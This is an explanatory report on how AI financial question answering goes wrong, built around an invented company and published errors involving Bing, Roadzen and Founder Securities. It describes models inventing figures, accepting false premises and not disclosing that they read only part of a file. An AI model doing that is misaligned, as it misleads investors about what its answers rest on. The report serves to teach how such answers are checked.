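# Over-reliance on automated financial question answering: how AI answers about company accounts go wrong and how to check them

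## How an AI system answers a question about a company's accounts

In financial question answering, an AI system uses company reports, tables, earnings calls or market data to answer a question. A user who types "how fast did revenue grow last year?" gets a percentage, usually in a sentence or two and sometimes with a link to a source. The answer comes from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a great deal of text that writes word by word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built around LLMs. Most products now add software that searches for documents, opens them and does calculations, and either the model or this software can introduce a wrong figure.

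### Who asks, and with which products

Many professional investors do this routinely. In May 2026, the Center for Audit Quality, a policy body for US auditors, polled 100 institutional investors with at least $500 million under management, according to *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026). *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, a summary of the poll by the law firm Cooley, reports that 60% regularly used AI on earnings-call transcripts and 41% on annual and quarterly filings. The most common use with filings was extracting financial or operating metrics. These figures are rough because each percentage point represents one respondent.

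Business journalists work from the same documents but have less time. In *From lab to newsroom* (2025), Chris Peters of Reuters told the publishers' association WAN-IFRA that 250 to 300 Reuters journalists put out around 100,000 business alerts a month. Fact Genie, an in-house tool, scans a whole press release in under five seconds and suggests which facts to send as alerts. Roush (2026), citing a Nieman Lab article, reports that some financial alerts now go out in six to eight seconds.

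Estimates of AI use among private investors vary a good deal depending on who was surveyed. YouGov's *DIY investors* reports that 14% of Americans who invest without an adviser use AI tools. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* puts the share at 23% for British private investors, with 36% among those under 35 and 5% among those over 55. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July 2026 survey by Britain's financial regulator, puts it at four in five, but the survey covered only people aged 18 to 40 and counted anyone who had ever used AI for help with investing.

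People who ask AI systems about stocks mostly want interpretation. In *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, Li and three co-authors studied more than 1.7 million stock queries on one of China's largest AI platforms. Of these, 77.6% involved integrating information, such as explaining a cause or comparing two firms, and only 3.3% asked for a summary. An answer that integrates information may use a figure from the accounts without ever stating it separately for the reader to look up.

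General chatbots serve all three groups. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for banks and investment firms. Its rival Anthropic had offered a version of Claude for financial analysis since July 2025 (Forlini, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*, 2026). Specialist research platforms such as AlphaSense search filings and call transcripts and return answers with citations (Bloomberg Government, *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*, 2026).

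Data terminals, the subscription systems that trading floors use to look up prices and accounts, now have chat boxes too. Bloomberg announced in *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026) that ASKB, its Terminal's chat interface, had become generally available. Brokerage apps offer narrower assistants. Cortex, which Robinhood sells to subscribers of its trading app, answers questions about stocks and a customer's holdings, but it cannot browse the open web and does not recommend buying or selling.

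### The documents

A filing is a report that a company must submit to a regulator, which in the United States is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's public database, EDGAR, holds each company's annual reports (form 10-K), quarterly reports (10-Q) and 8-Ks, in which the company discloses single events such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive. Companies usually announce their results before filing these reports, in a press release called an earnings release, where management chooses what to put first. Executives then take analysts' questions on an earnings call, and transcripts circulate soon afterwards. The footnotes to the accounts explain how the company calculated its figures, including what belongs to each division, what has changed since last year and what a one-line total contains.

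*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its test questions on 2,472 filings from 43 companies, which total roughly 40 million words. Much of the appeal of asking an AI system is not having to read through so much text to find one number.

### Northfield Tools, an invented company

Northfield Tools does not exist. Suppose that it sells tools through two divisions, Professional and Consumer, and that its annual report for fiscal 2026, the year that ended on 31 January 2026, contains these figures in thousands of dollars:

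| Thousands of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional revenue | 812,300 | |
| Consumer revenue | 472,300 | |
| Total revenue | 1,284,600 | 1,197,300 (restated from 1,212,500) |
| Operating income | 96,400 | 83,800 |
| Adjusted operating income | 121,900 | |

An investor asks how fast Northfield's revenue grew and what its operating margin was. Revenue rose by 87,300, from 1,197,300 to 1,284,600, so the correct growth rate is 7.3%. Operating income is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. The operating margin is that income as a share of revenue, so the correct figure is 96,400 divided by 1,284,600, or 7.5%.

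A fiscal year is a company's own accounting year. It may end in any month, and a company may name it after either calendar year it touches. Eleven months of Northfield's fiscal 2026 fell in 2025, so a person who asks about "2025" could reasonably mean either column.

A restatement is a later correction or re-presentation of a published figure. Northfield first reported fiscal 2025 revenue of 1,212,500 and now reports 1,197,300. Both figures appear in its annual reports, but a growth calculation should use the later one because the company has prepared it on the same basis as this year's figure.

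Reported figures follow accounting rules, either US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) or the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) that many other countries use. Adjusted figures leave out items that management chooses to exclude. Northfield's adjusted operating income is 25,500 higher than its reported operating income, and this difference is the net amount management has excluded. Companies normally publish a reconciliation, a small table listing each item that makes up the difference between the two figures. The investor asked for the operating margin without specifying an adjusted one, so the answer should use the reported figure.

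The consensus estimate is the average of analysts' forecasts. Headlines would call Northfield's revenue of 1,284,600 a beat if the consensus estimate was lower, and a miss if it was higher. "Beat" and "miss" can also describe results compared with guidance, which is management's own forecast. The "beat or miss" questions in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), a test of AI systems on the work of a junior analyst, compare results with guidance.

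Many filings use XBRL, a system of machine-readable tags that attach a concept, a period, a unit and an entity to each number. The tag on 1,284,600 would identify it as Northfield Tools' revenue in US dollars for 1 February 2025 to 31 January 2026. It would also include the scale, so software would read $1,284,600,000 where a person sees 1,284,600 under a heading about thousands.

### Five steps from question to reply

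The system first has to identify the company, period, measure and basis (reported or adjusted, restated or original) that the question refers to. People make this harder than they realise. One of Vals AI's sample questions asks for Salesforce's revenue in the quarter that ended on 31 December 2024. Salesforce's fiscal year ends on 31 January, so its quarters end in April, July, October and January, and no such quarter exists. The system must either point this out or pick a neighbouring quarter without saying so.

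Next comes retrieval, in which the system finds the documents or passages it will answer from. Typically the software has already cut each filing into pieces. It scores the pieces against the question and passes the best few to the model. Jiang and colleagues tried several scoring methods. Keyword search gives higher scores to pieces that share words with the question. Semantic search converts the question and each piece into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the pieces whose lists are closest to the question's. A hybrid combines the two scores. The model receives only the pieces that retrieval selects. For Northfield, these should include the income statement from the fiscal 2026 report, but the fiscal 2025 report has an almost identically worded income statement, with revenue of 1,212,500.

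Once the system has found the page, it must read the right cell. For example, it may need to take total revenue rather than the Professional line, use this year's column, and read the figure in thousands rather than millions. If it works from XBRL tags or a vendor's database, it can look the figure up directly, but it still has to choose among similar concepts.

The system then calculates the answer. The Northfield example takes one subtraction and two divisions. An LLM can write out the arithmetic as text, or it can pass the numbers to a calculator or a short program. When a question to ASKB involves data analysis, the system generates code in Bloomberg's query language, which the user can move into a spreadsheet, according to The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*. The user can then check the code as well as the result.

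In the fifth step, the system words the reply. It rounds and labels the figures and often adds an unrequested explanation, which can give a false reason for a correct number.

An answer published by Vals AI shows all five steps. The question was how much the number of shares Netflix bought back changed, in percentage terms, between the fourth quarter of 2023 and the fourth quarter of 2024. The human expert searched EDGAR for Netflix, chose the two annual reports, found the table of share purchases in each, added up the shares bought from October to December and calculated the change. The AI system used the same two reports and found 5,477,608 shares in the earlier quarter and 1,165,827 in the later one, a fall of 78.72%, compared with the expert's answer of 79%.

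The system then said that higher share prices had largely driven the decline, but its own table shows that Netflix bought fewer shares mainly because it spent far less on them. Multiplying each month's shares by the average price gives about $2.5 billion of purchases in the earlier quarter and $0.91 billion in the later one. Even at the 2023 prices, $0.91 billion would have bought only about two million shares.

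### From memory, from a file, or with tools

Not every answer passes through all five steps. A chatbot with no document to read retrieves nothing and instead produces the figure that best fits the preceding words, based on patterns learned in training. That figure may well be correct for a famous company's revenue from some years ago. But if training ended before Northfield's latest report came out, the chatbot could get that year's figure right only by luck. The answer also has no source page for a reader to check.

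The Reynolds Center's *New AI tools that are genuinely useful to business journalists* (2026) cites IBM researchers who compare answering from memory to a closed-book exam and answering from supplied documents to an open-book one. NotebookLM, a Google research tool, takes the open-book approach, drawing only on sources the user has added and citing the line behind each answer. When editors wanted a profile of Oracle's founder Larry Ellison within a couple of days, Sebastian Herrera of *The Wall Street Journal* uploaded old interviews and articles to NotebookLM. Users who upload a file do part of the retrieval themselves. Someone who uploads Northfield's fiscal 2025 report has already chosen the period, rightly or wrongly, but the software still has to find the right passage in the file.

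An agent is an LLM that works in several steps with tools such as search, a document reader and a calculator. The agents in Vals AI's test could search EDGAR and the web, break up long filings and query the extracted text. Claude Opus 4.7, which led the test in June 2026, took an average of four and a half minutes per question and cost 80 cents. The "deep research" modes of the big chatbots, which plan and then gather material for a report, can run for half an hour or more. An agent can fetch a report that the user forgot to upload, but it can also fetch the wrong one, and a user who sees only the final paragraph cannot tell which report it used.

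A bad answer looks much the same whether the system failed to find the right page or misread it. To separate these failures, Jiang and colleagues tested models both with the correct passages supplied and with passages the software had to retrieve. Ordinary users seldom get that comparison. The same chat box may also search for one question and answer the next from memory, in similar prose.

### What over-reliance means

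Over-reliance is accepting or acting on an AI answer more readily than its accuracy warrants. Accuracy here means how often the system gets that kind of question right, so a person can over-rely on an answer that happens to be correct. Heavy use alone is not over-reliance, because an analyst can ask a system a hundred questions a day to save time and still check every figure against the company's filings before using it.

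Two surveys measured investors' attitudes to AI, but not over-reliance itself. The FCA found that 38% of the young investors it surveyed thought it fine to make an investment decision solely on AI output, although 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources. In the Center for Audit Quality's poll, according to Cooley, 54% of professional investors said they trusted AI insights but verified them, and 33% mostly or completely trusted them. Neither survey compared these attitudes with how often AI answers were right, or observed what people did with the answers.

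In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Ramachandran, the agency's chief technology officer, writes that its summarising and translation tools give journalists a starting point, which they then edit, verify and answer for. This is the company's own account, but it rightly makes a named person responsible for looking at the output. *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (OpenAI, 2026) promises citations that let bankers trace a figure to a particular table or passage, but these help only when a banker opens the source and checks the figure.

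The person checking also has to know what to look for. At a panel reported by the Reynolds Center, Isabella Cota of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists warned colleagues that AI can give journalists "the illusion that we've become experts so quickly". A reader who doesn't know that companies sometimes restate past figures will find 1,212,500 in Northfield's old report, see that it matches the AI's answer, and think the check is done.

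## Published errors and the checks that would have caught them

Chatbots have publicly misreported company results since they first appeared in search engines. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft demonstrated a new version of its Bing search engine, built on an LLM, and asked it for the main points of an earnings release from the clothing retailer Gap. The release was open in the browser beside the chat box. Bing gave an operating margin of 5.9%, but Gap had published a reported margin of 4.6% and an adjusted one of 3.9%. Bing also gave an "adjusted" gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods) of 37.4%. In the release, 37.4% was the reported gross margin and the adjusted one was 38.7%.

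About a week later, Dmitri Brereton, a software engineer, compared the answer with the release and wrote about the differences. Fortune (2023) reports that in the same week as Microsoft's demonstration, an advert for Google's chatbot Bard contained a mistake about astronomy, which came to light before Google's launch event in Paris. Astronomers could spot that mistake on sight, but to find the errors about Gap, somebody had to open the release and look for each number.

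Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of its news stories in January 2025. The New York Times reported that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries by late March, while Bloomberg said that 99% of them met its editorial standards. Readers could check the summaries against the full article, written by a reporter, directly underneath, but readers of the article about Roadzen five months later had no such text to check against.

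### Roadzen: an estimate almost twice too high

Roadzen, a small Nasdaq-listed company, sells technology for car insurance. After the market closed on 13 August 2025, it announced revenue of $10.9 million for the first quarter of its fiscal 2026, up 22% from a year earlier. The next day the Motley Fool, an American investing site, published an article about the results under the byline "JesterAI", the site's name for a system that combines several LLMs with its own software.

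The Motley Fool's *Roadzen Posts 22% Q1 Revenue Gain* reported that analysts had expected revenue of $21.26 million and that Roadzen had fallen 48.7% short. Analysts had actually expected $11.4 million, as Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data* explains. Nasdaq.com, AOL and other sites also carried the article. Roadzen's shares fell 10.2% that day. The Motley Fool corrected its text on Friday, and Roadzen issued a press release rebutting the original on Monday 18 August.

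The false percentage was calculated correctly from the false estimate. The gap between $21.26 million and $10.9 million is $10.36 million, or 48.7% of the estimate. With the true estimate of $11.4 million, the gap is $0.5 million, or 4.4%. MarketBeat (2025) gives the figures to one more digit, as $10.87 million against $11.41 million, a miss of 4.7%. The miss is smaller with the rounded figures because the result rounds up and the estimate rounds down. Roadzen's own release, which the data site Quiver Quantitative reproduces in full, puts the miss at 4.8%. By all three calculations, the company came in slightly below expectations.

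The rebuttal wasn't fully accurate either. Roadzen wrote that the article implied a miss of "over 50%", and Quartz repeated this in the line under its headline. Roadzen's revenue was $10.9 million, so a miss of more than 50% would require an estimate above $21.8 million, and the article's estimate was lower than that. Roadzen also described its loss of five cents a share as in line with expectations, although MarketBeat gives the consensus as a loss of four cents. These discrepancies are small compared with an estimate that was wrong by almost $10 million, but a reader who took every figure from the correction would still have got a wrong figure.

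The article's other figures gave an editor good reason to look up the $21.26 million estimate before publishing. The article reported that revenue had risen 22% to $10.9 million, so it had been about $8.9 million a year earlier. An estimate of $21.26 million would therefore have implied growth of about 138%. The true estimate implied growth of about 28%, which is ambitious but plausible for a company that then managed 22%.

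The expected earnings were also odd. According to the article, analysts had forecast a profit of one cent a share, which would mean they expected a loss-making company to more than double its revenue and become profitable in the same quarter. Two wrong estimates suggest that the system used the wrong set of forecasts, rather than misreading a single number.

It is not publicly known how those forecasts got into the article. A note in it credits the consensus estimates to FactSet, a financial data company. Roadzen says that the figures did not come from the analysts who cover it and had no factual basis. JesterAI may have invented them, taken them from the wrong row or period, or accurately copied a record that was already wrong. The last possibility matters for anyone who relies on a system connected to a professional database, because the model can copy the data correctly and still publish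 a false number.

Only two analysts covered Roadzen, one at Maxim and one at ThinkEquity. With so few forecasts, one wrong entry can badly distort the average, but checking the average against both forecasts is also quick.

A less extreme error would have been much harder to notice. Suppose analysts expected Northfield Tools, the invented company from earlier, to report revenue of 1,275,000 thousand dollars, but an AI system gives the estimate as 1,310,000. Northfield's actual revenue of 1,284,600 beat the true estimate but looks like a miss against the false one. The true estimate implies growth of 6.5% and the false one 9.4%. Both look reasonable, so the only way to catch this error is to find out where the estimate came from.

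### What the article did to the share price

Quartz's headline links the fall in Roadzen's shares to the article, but Thursday was also the first trading day after the results came out. Some investors will have sold because revenue was nearly 5% below the estimate, or because the loss was a cent larger than expected. We would need to know when the article appeared on Thursday, and how the price moved before and after, to separate those sales from sales by people who believed the article.

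The rebound on Monday is better evidence. Roadzen had no new results to announce, but its shares were up 11.5% by the afternoon. Leaving Friday's trading aside, a 10.2% fall followed by an 11.5% rise returns a price almost exactly to where it started, as one would expect if the article had caused most of the fall and the rebuttal had undone it.

Besides correcting the article, Roadzen's rebuttal reminded investors that both analysts rated the shares a "Buy", with price targets of $4 and $5, and quoted its chief executive on the company's solid quarter. According to Quiver Quantitative's figures, the chief executive had bought shares over the previous six months at an average of about $1.10. At that price, a change of only eleven cents is 10%. The article probably did push the price down, but it is unclear how much of the 10.2% fall it caused.

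### How the false estimate outlived its correction

Syndication is the arrangement by which one publisher's articles appear on other publishers' sites. The original publisher can correct its own page within minutes, but each partner then has to replace or remove its copy. In Roadzen's case they did different things:

| Where | What a reader would have found | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Motley Fool | Corrected estimates and an editor's note | From 15 August 2025 |
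| Nasdaq.com | No article, because the site had removed it | By 18 August 2025 |
| AOL | An article still online | 18 August 2025 |
| finanzen.net, a German finance site | The estimate of $21.26 million and the 48.7% miss, with no correction | November 2025 |
| AllMind AI, a site with short market summaries | The 48.7% miss | May 2026 |

The editor's note on the corrected article said that an earlier version "used incorrect analyst estimates" and that the numbers had since changed, but it did not give the old figures. A reader who saw the first version on Thursday and returned on Friday would have had to remember the $21.26 million to see what was different.

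The copy on finanzen.net had no note. It contained only the article's opening paragraph, including the false estimate, and a link to the full text at the Motley Fool. Readers could have reached the corrected version through the link, but anyone who stopped at the paragraph had no reason to think anything was wrong. The page also credited the text to "MotleyFool" rather than JesterAI, which removed the sign that a machine had written it.

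AllMind AI's *Roadzen Posts 22% Q1 Revenue Gain* repeats the figure but also omits the estimate behind it. Its summary states that Roadzen "significantly missed analyst estimates by 48.7%", without giving the $21.26 million from which that percentage was calculated. A reader can still check the estimate against last year's revenue, but first has to recover it by dividing $10.9 million by 0.513.

These leftover copies are a problem for AI systems that search the web. A passage about a 48.7% miss closely matches the question "did Roadzen miss estimates?", so retrieval may well pick it. If the search also brings up a second copy, the two will seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same article. MarketBeat's $11.41 million is a more useful check because it doesn't come from that article. Counting the sites that agree helps little unless they got their numbers separately.

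### Founder Securities: an old meeting with a new date

On 9 June 2026 Founder Securities, a large Chinese broker, published its weekly property market report, signed by two licensed analysts. According to the report's summary, the executive meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, had set out new work on property on 7 June 2026: putting existing policies into effect, preparing further measures to reduce the stock of unsold homes, and speeding up China's move to a new model of property development.

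There was no such meeting that day. Reporters for Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), in *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), checked the Chinese government's website and found that the passage matched the official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024. The nearest meeting in 2026 was on 5 June and did not deal with property. Bishop's newsletter *State Council on VC and real estate; 4 Americans stabbed in Jilin* (2024) described the 2024 meeting in English a few days later, including the reports that ministers heard on the property market.

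Everything in the passage was genuine apart from the year. Guancha (观察者网), in *虚构国务院楼市新政，方正证券AI写研报闹乌龙* (2026), prints the official 2024 text next to the broker's version, which condenses it and keeps the main points in the same order. An assistant who searched for the key phrases would have found them on a government website, and could have approved the passage without looking at the date at the top of the page. Northfield's old revenue figure could pass a check in the same way, because it does appear in an annual report, but the wrong one.

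The day of the week was also a clue. 7 June 2026 was a Sunday, whereas the 2024 meeting and the one on 5 June 2026 were both on Fridays. The cabinet could have met on a Sunday, but that was unlikely enough that somebody should have checked the date on the government's website, which would have settled the matter.

The detail was relevant to the report's title, which began with the claim that central and local government policies were gaining force. A new cabinet decision two days earlier would have been strong support for that claim. The analysts also quoted the meeting at greater length in their review of recent policy, so a colleague could have queried it in two places.

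### How the wrong date may have got in

The first press reports appeared on 15 June. ChiNext Observer (创业板观察), in *分析师用AI写研报搞了个大乌龙* (2026), found almost the same false wording on several self-published accounts online, which gave the date as 6 June 2026. It suggests that the analysts or their AI system picked up the passage from such polluted material. This is plausible, but the analysts' report gave 7 June, the correct day and month of the original, so those posts cannot have supplied the whole date. Either another post gave the 7th, or a person or a program started from the 2024 text and changed the year.

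Several people in the industry told reporters that LLMs typically produce complete content with the wrong date. ChiNext Observer adds that analysts who follow property policy for a living could not have been mistaken about such an important meeting. This is a good argument that no attentive expert wrote or reread the sentence, but a weaker one that AI wrote it, since a hurried junior copying from a website or an old file could have made the same mistake.

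The headlines in Guancha and ChiNext Observer nevertheless present the use of AI as a fact. Economic Information Daily is more careful and says that the cause has not been settled. 21st Century Business Herald, whose article 方正证券资讯 (2026) reposted as *错把旧闻当新政！方正证券研报“大乌龙” 敲响AI投研合规警钟*, is also more careful. It sent Founder questions on 16 June and had received no answer when it published. It argues that the broker's quality control failed whether or not an AI system was responsible, which seems right, because a reviewer could have caught the error by opening the official account of the meeting.

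According to ChiNext Observer, weekly reports are a likely place for such errors because analysts fill in a fixed template with new data and public announcements, often quickly, and seldom check each item against its original source. Reviewers are also less likely to question policy language that sounds right. Guancha raises the possibility that Founder valued the number of reports above their quality and left its analysts too little time to check basic facts.

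By 17 June the report had disappeared from Wind and iFinD, two data terminals that Chinese investors use. On Wind, the latest property weekly by the same two analysts was the one from 2 June. Removing the report stops new readers from finding the mistake, but it doesn't alert a client who had already saved the report or copied the meeting into a presentation. The Motley Fool's short note was at least visible to people who returned to the page.

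Cases like these are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. ChiNext Observer wrote in June that Chinese brokers had not seen widespread distortion of research by AI since the start of 2025, though it also recalled a broker's slide from that year claiming that 80% of private investors had lost money. Both the figure and its supposed source were wrong. In October the Securities Association of China, the industry's own body, told brokers that individual analysts had publicly used AI-generated content containing errors without verifying it, and recommended a ban on the practice, according to *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* in Securities Times (证券时报).

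## The kinds of error and how each one shows

An AI system can make a mistake at any step from question to reply and still get the other steps right, so most of a wrong answer may be correct. The 48.7% shortfall in the Roadzen article was calculated correctly from the wrong forecast, and the Founder Securities report gave the wrong year for a real announcement. The table shows how some mistakes of this kind would affect an answer about Northfield Tools, whose revenue grew 7.3% and whose operating margin was 7.5%.

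| What the system does | Wrong answer | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a question that assumes revenue fell | "Weaker demand reduced revenue" | None, unless the answer gives both years' revenue |
| Treats the fiscal 2025 report as the latest | Revenue of $1,212.5 million | The date of the cited report |
| Takes Professional revenue for the total | Operating margin of 11.9% | Revenue of $812.3 million, if the answer states it |
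| Swaps the two years' columns | Revenue fell by 6.8% | None |
| Reads thousands as millions | Revenue of $1.28 trillion | A sum far too large for a toolmaker |
| Uses adjusted operating income | Operating margin of 9.5% | None, unless the answer says "adjusted" |
| Compares with fiscal 2025 revenue before restatement | Revenue grew by 5.9% | None |
| Matches "2025" to the year that ended in January 2025 | Operating margin of 7.0% | None, unless the answer gives the year's end date |
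| Confuses percentage points with per cent | "The margin rose by 0.5%" | The two margins, 7.0% and 7.5%, if the answer gives them |
| Adds an explanation | "Professional drove the growth" | No figures to support it |
| Invents a missing figure | Consumer revenue of $441.0 million in fiscal 2025 | No citation, or one to a page without the number |

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) contains the widest collection of real examples. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk are staff members of Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, but wrote in their own names. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score each company in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index, on how likely its shares were to beat the index.

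They made the request in three ways. The first was a plain question that a casual investor might type. The second specified twelve measures and the weight of each. In the third, a person checked the chatbot's answer to the second prompt and had it correct its mistakes over several rounds.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sorted the mistakes into 22 types. They saw these types across chatbots, prompts and months, although later versions of the chatbots made fewer mistakes. They chose not to publish error rates because the rates depend heavily on the prompt and the model version, so their list shows which types of mistake happen but not how often.

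Studies that count errors are hard to compare. *FinSAgent* (2026), which tests a system for answering questions about SEC filings, assigns each wrong answer one main cause. Jiang and colleagues had three LLMs judge the answers and kept every cause any of them named, so one bad answer could count several times.

### Questions with a gap or a mistake in them

"What was Northfield's margin last year?" doesn't specify which margin or which year. AI systems often pick an interpretation and answer when they should ask what the user means. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed a condition needed to answer each of a set of exam-style finance questions, while keeping the wording natural. General-purpose models tended to guess, and most models specialised in finance failed to identify what was missing.

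Rewording a financial question in everyday language can change its meaning. *Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) introduced FailSafeQA, which tests models with flawed questions and documents. Each of its 220 questions about US annual reports also has a misspelt version, a version cut down to search terms and a version without financial vocabulary. The test also gives models a badly scanned report, an irrelevant one or no report.

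Of the 24 models, OpenAI's o3-mini handled the rewording and bad scans best. It answered 98% of the original questions acceptably, and for 90% it also answered every altered version acceptably.

One of the examples treats "Why did the company make more money in 2017?" as a plain way of asking why revenue increased, but many people would take "make more money" to mean profit. Northfield's revenue grew by 7.3% and its operating income by 15.0%, so someone asking about profit could get an accurate answer about revenue instead.

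A question can also contain a false premise. If a user asks why Northfield's revenue fell when it didn't, a reply about weak demand continues the text more naturally than a correction does. The direct evidence comes from outside finance. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one small model, built to run on a user's own device, made up an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. The rate for Gemma, a comparable small model, was 42.7 percentage points lower, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

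*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a subtler problem. One test question asked for the total value of some goods without giving their price. When the researchers added that the seller was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't work out the total. When they added an invented price of $3, it multiplied and answered $42.

That is defensible, since the user had told it to assume the price. But when asked about a written passage, models sometimes attributed the invented detail to the passage. Similarly, an analyst who types "given that Northfield's tax rate was 21%" could get an answer that attributes the 21% to the annual report.

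### The wrong document

Similar company names cause some of the plainest retrieval errors. One chatbot in the Spanish study used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing company, instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, the travel technology company in the Ibex 35. A reader can spot this error if the answer names its source in full, but "Amadeus annual report" could refer to either company.

Comparisons need the right documents for every company involved. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, retrieval missed at least one company in 57.6% of questions about several companies. A model that receives passages about only one of two companies can still write a comparison. Even when it receives passages about both, it can confuse them. One model attributed another company's improved cash position to Cadiz, whose own had worsened, and also mixed 2021 figures into an analysis of 2020.

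Whether an AI tool finds evidence from the right year depends partly on its search method. Semantic search easily confuses two years' reports because companies reuse so much of their wording, whereas keyword search can match the year itself. For questions that followed one company over several years, keyword search found evidence from the right year 94.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for semantic search. Semantic search was better at finding passages about several companies at once. Users rarely know which method a product uses.

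A system may also find an outdated source, such as a genuine document that a newer one has replaced (Northfield's fiscal 2025 report) or a web page that nobody has updated (the leftover copies of the Roadzen article). Uploading the right file reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw chatbots reuse information from earlier queries. They also saw a chatbot read a whole attachment for one request but only a small part for an equivalent one, and the chatbots did not always disclose that they had read only part of a file.

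### Misread tables

A person reading a printed table can look up the column to check the year, but an LLM usually receives the table as lines of text, where the year and the unit may be far from the number. One of the chatbots in the Spanish study took a company's price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by earnings per share, from the wrong row of a web table. It reported 18.34, an ordinary value for that ratio.

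Swapping columns can reverse a conclusion. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model answering a question about where a company earned its revenue. It found the right two percentages, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but assigned each to the other year, which turned a fall into a rise. Both numbers were in the filings, so a reader who only searched for them would have missed the error.

Mistaking one division's figure for the whole company's is a similar error. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested AI agents on 500 questions, each asking for a single number from a financial database. The most accurate agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, got 46 wrong. In nine of those, it chose the wrong line of data, such as gross instead of net production, or a component instead of the total.

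Errors of scale are easier to see if the reader knows roughly how big the company is. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid figures in the text of annual reports from 453 large US companies and asked models to restore them from the tables. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, restored 37.0% correctly. It would have scored 57.7% if answers wrong only in scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million", had counted as correct.

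This kind of mistake doesn't show up in ratios. If a system reads both of Northfield's revenue figures as millions, it still calculates growth of 7.3% because the error cancels out. A correct percentage therefore doesn't guarantee that the amount beside it is correct.

Accounts usually print negative numbers in brackets. If Northfield had made an operating loss, the table would show it as (96,400), and a system that dropped the brackets would report a margin of 7.5% instead of minus 7.5%. A reader couldn't detect the error from the percentage alone. Such errors seem to be rare, at least when the data come from a database. Only one of the 46 errors that Kim and Huang examined was a wrong sign.

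### Genuine figures that answer another question

The hardest mistakes to see use a real number from the company's own report. Northfield's adjusted operating income of 121,900 gives a margin of 9.5%, which is plausible for a toolmaker. The only sign of a mistake is that the answer calls 9.5% the "operating margin" without the word "adjusted", which implies that it is the reported margin. Bing made the reverse mistake with Gap in 2023, calling the company's reported gross margin "adjusted".

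*FinReasoning* (2026) calls this kind of mistake terminology confusion, where a term is replaced by a similar one with a different definition or scope. To test whether models can detect it, the researchers instructed an LLM to plant plausible, well-hidden errors of this kind in financial texts. The same errors happen by accident in ordinary use, particularly since companies often put the adjusted figure first in an earnings release.

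Growth figures can also go wrong because of the earlier year's figure. A system that takes each year's revenue from that year's own report will compare Northfield's 1,284,600 for fiscal 2026 with 1,212,500 for fiscal 2025 and get 5.9%. It should have used the restated 2025 figure, which is in the next column of the 2026 report. The answer still looks thorough because it draws on both reports, and a link to each would make it look more so.

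The best agent in Kim and Huang's test made 46 errors, 29 of them by choosing the wrong period. The database labelled each fiscal year by the calendar year in which it began, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 was "2022". The agent used the year in which it ended and queried "2023". Under the database's rule, Northfield's fiscal 2026 would appear as "2025".

The database also stored each company forecast under the period in which the company announced it. One question was about the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave in March 2021 for the following quarter. Agents looked under that quarter and found $60 million, which came from a later announcement. The correct figure was $56.5 million.

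For companies outside the US, the same agent answered 95.8% of questions correctly when the fiscal year ended in December and 64.7% when it ended in March, though the March figure rests on only 17 questions. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, the company that owns the database, and they blame the database's undocumented labels rather than the agent's reasoning. Other databases label years differently, so their share of period errors may differ, but they face the same underlying problem because no single rule for naming fiscal years fits every company.

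A system can also produce a meaningless ratio by combining figures from different years or in different currencies, even if each figure is accurate. Chatbots in the Spanish study paired 2025 earnings per share with a 2024 share price, and debt in dollars with a market value in euros.

### Calculations

Northfield's operating margin rose from 7.0% to 7.5%, an increase of 0.5 percentage points, or about 7% of the earlier margin. An answer that the margin "rose by 0.5%" would strictly mean a rise from 7.0% to about 7.04%. An answer that it "rose by 7%" is correct, but a hurried reader may take it to mean seven percentage points or confuse it with revenue growth.

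The evidence is mixed on whether models do worse as a calculation gets longer. In the main test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 restored 91.1% of figures that it only had to look up and 77.8% of those that combined two measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the combined figures (96.3%) than on the looked-up ones (91.8%). Only ten calculations used three or more measures, and GPT-4.1 got three of them right and Gemini nine. The researchers kept only figures that three LLMs agreed were possible to work out, which probably made the test easier.

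A more serious error is to choose the wrong calculation and carry it out correctly. In one question, a property fund had bought 90% of a venture, and the venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. Asked to work out what the fund paid, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million.

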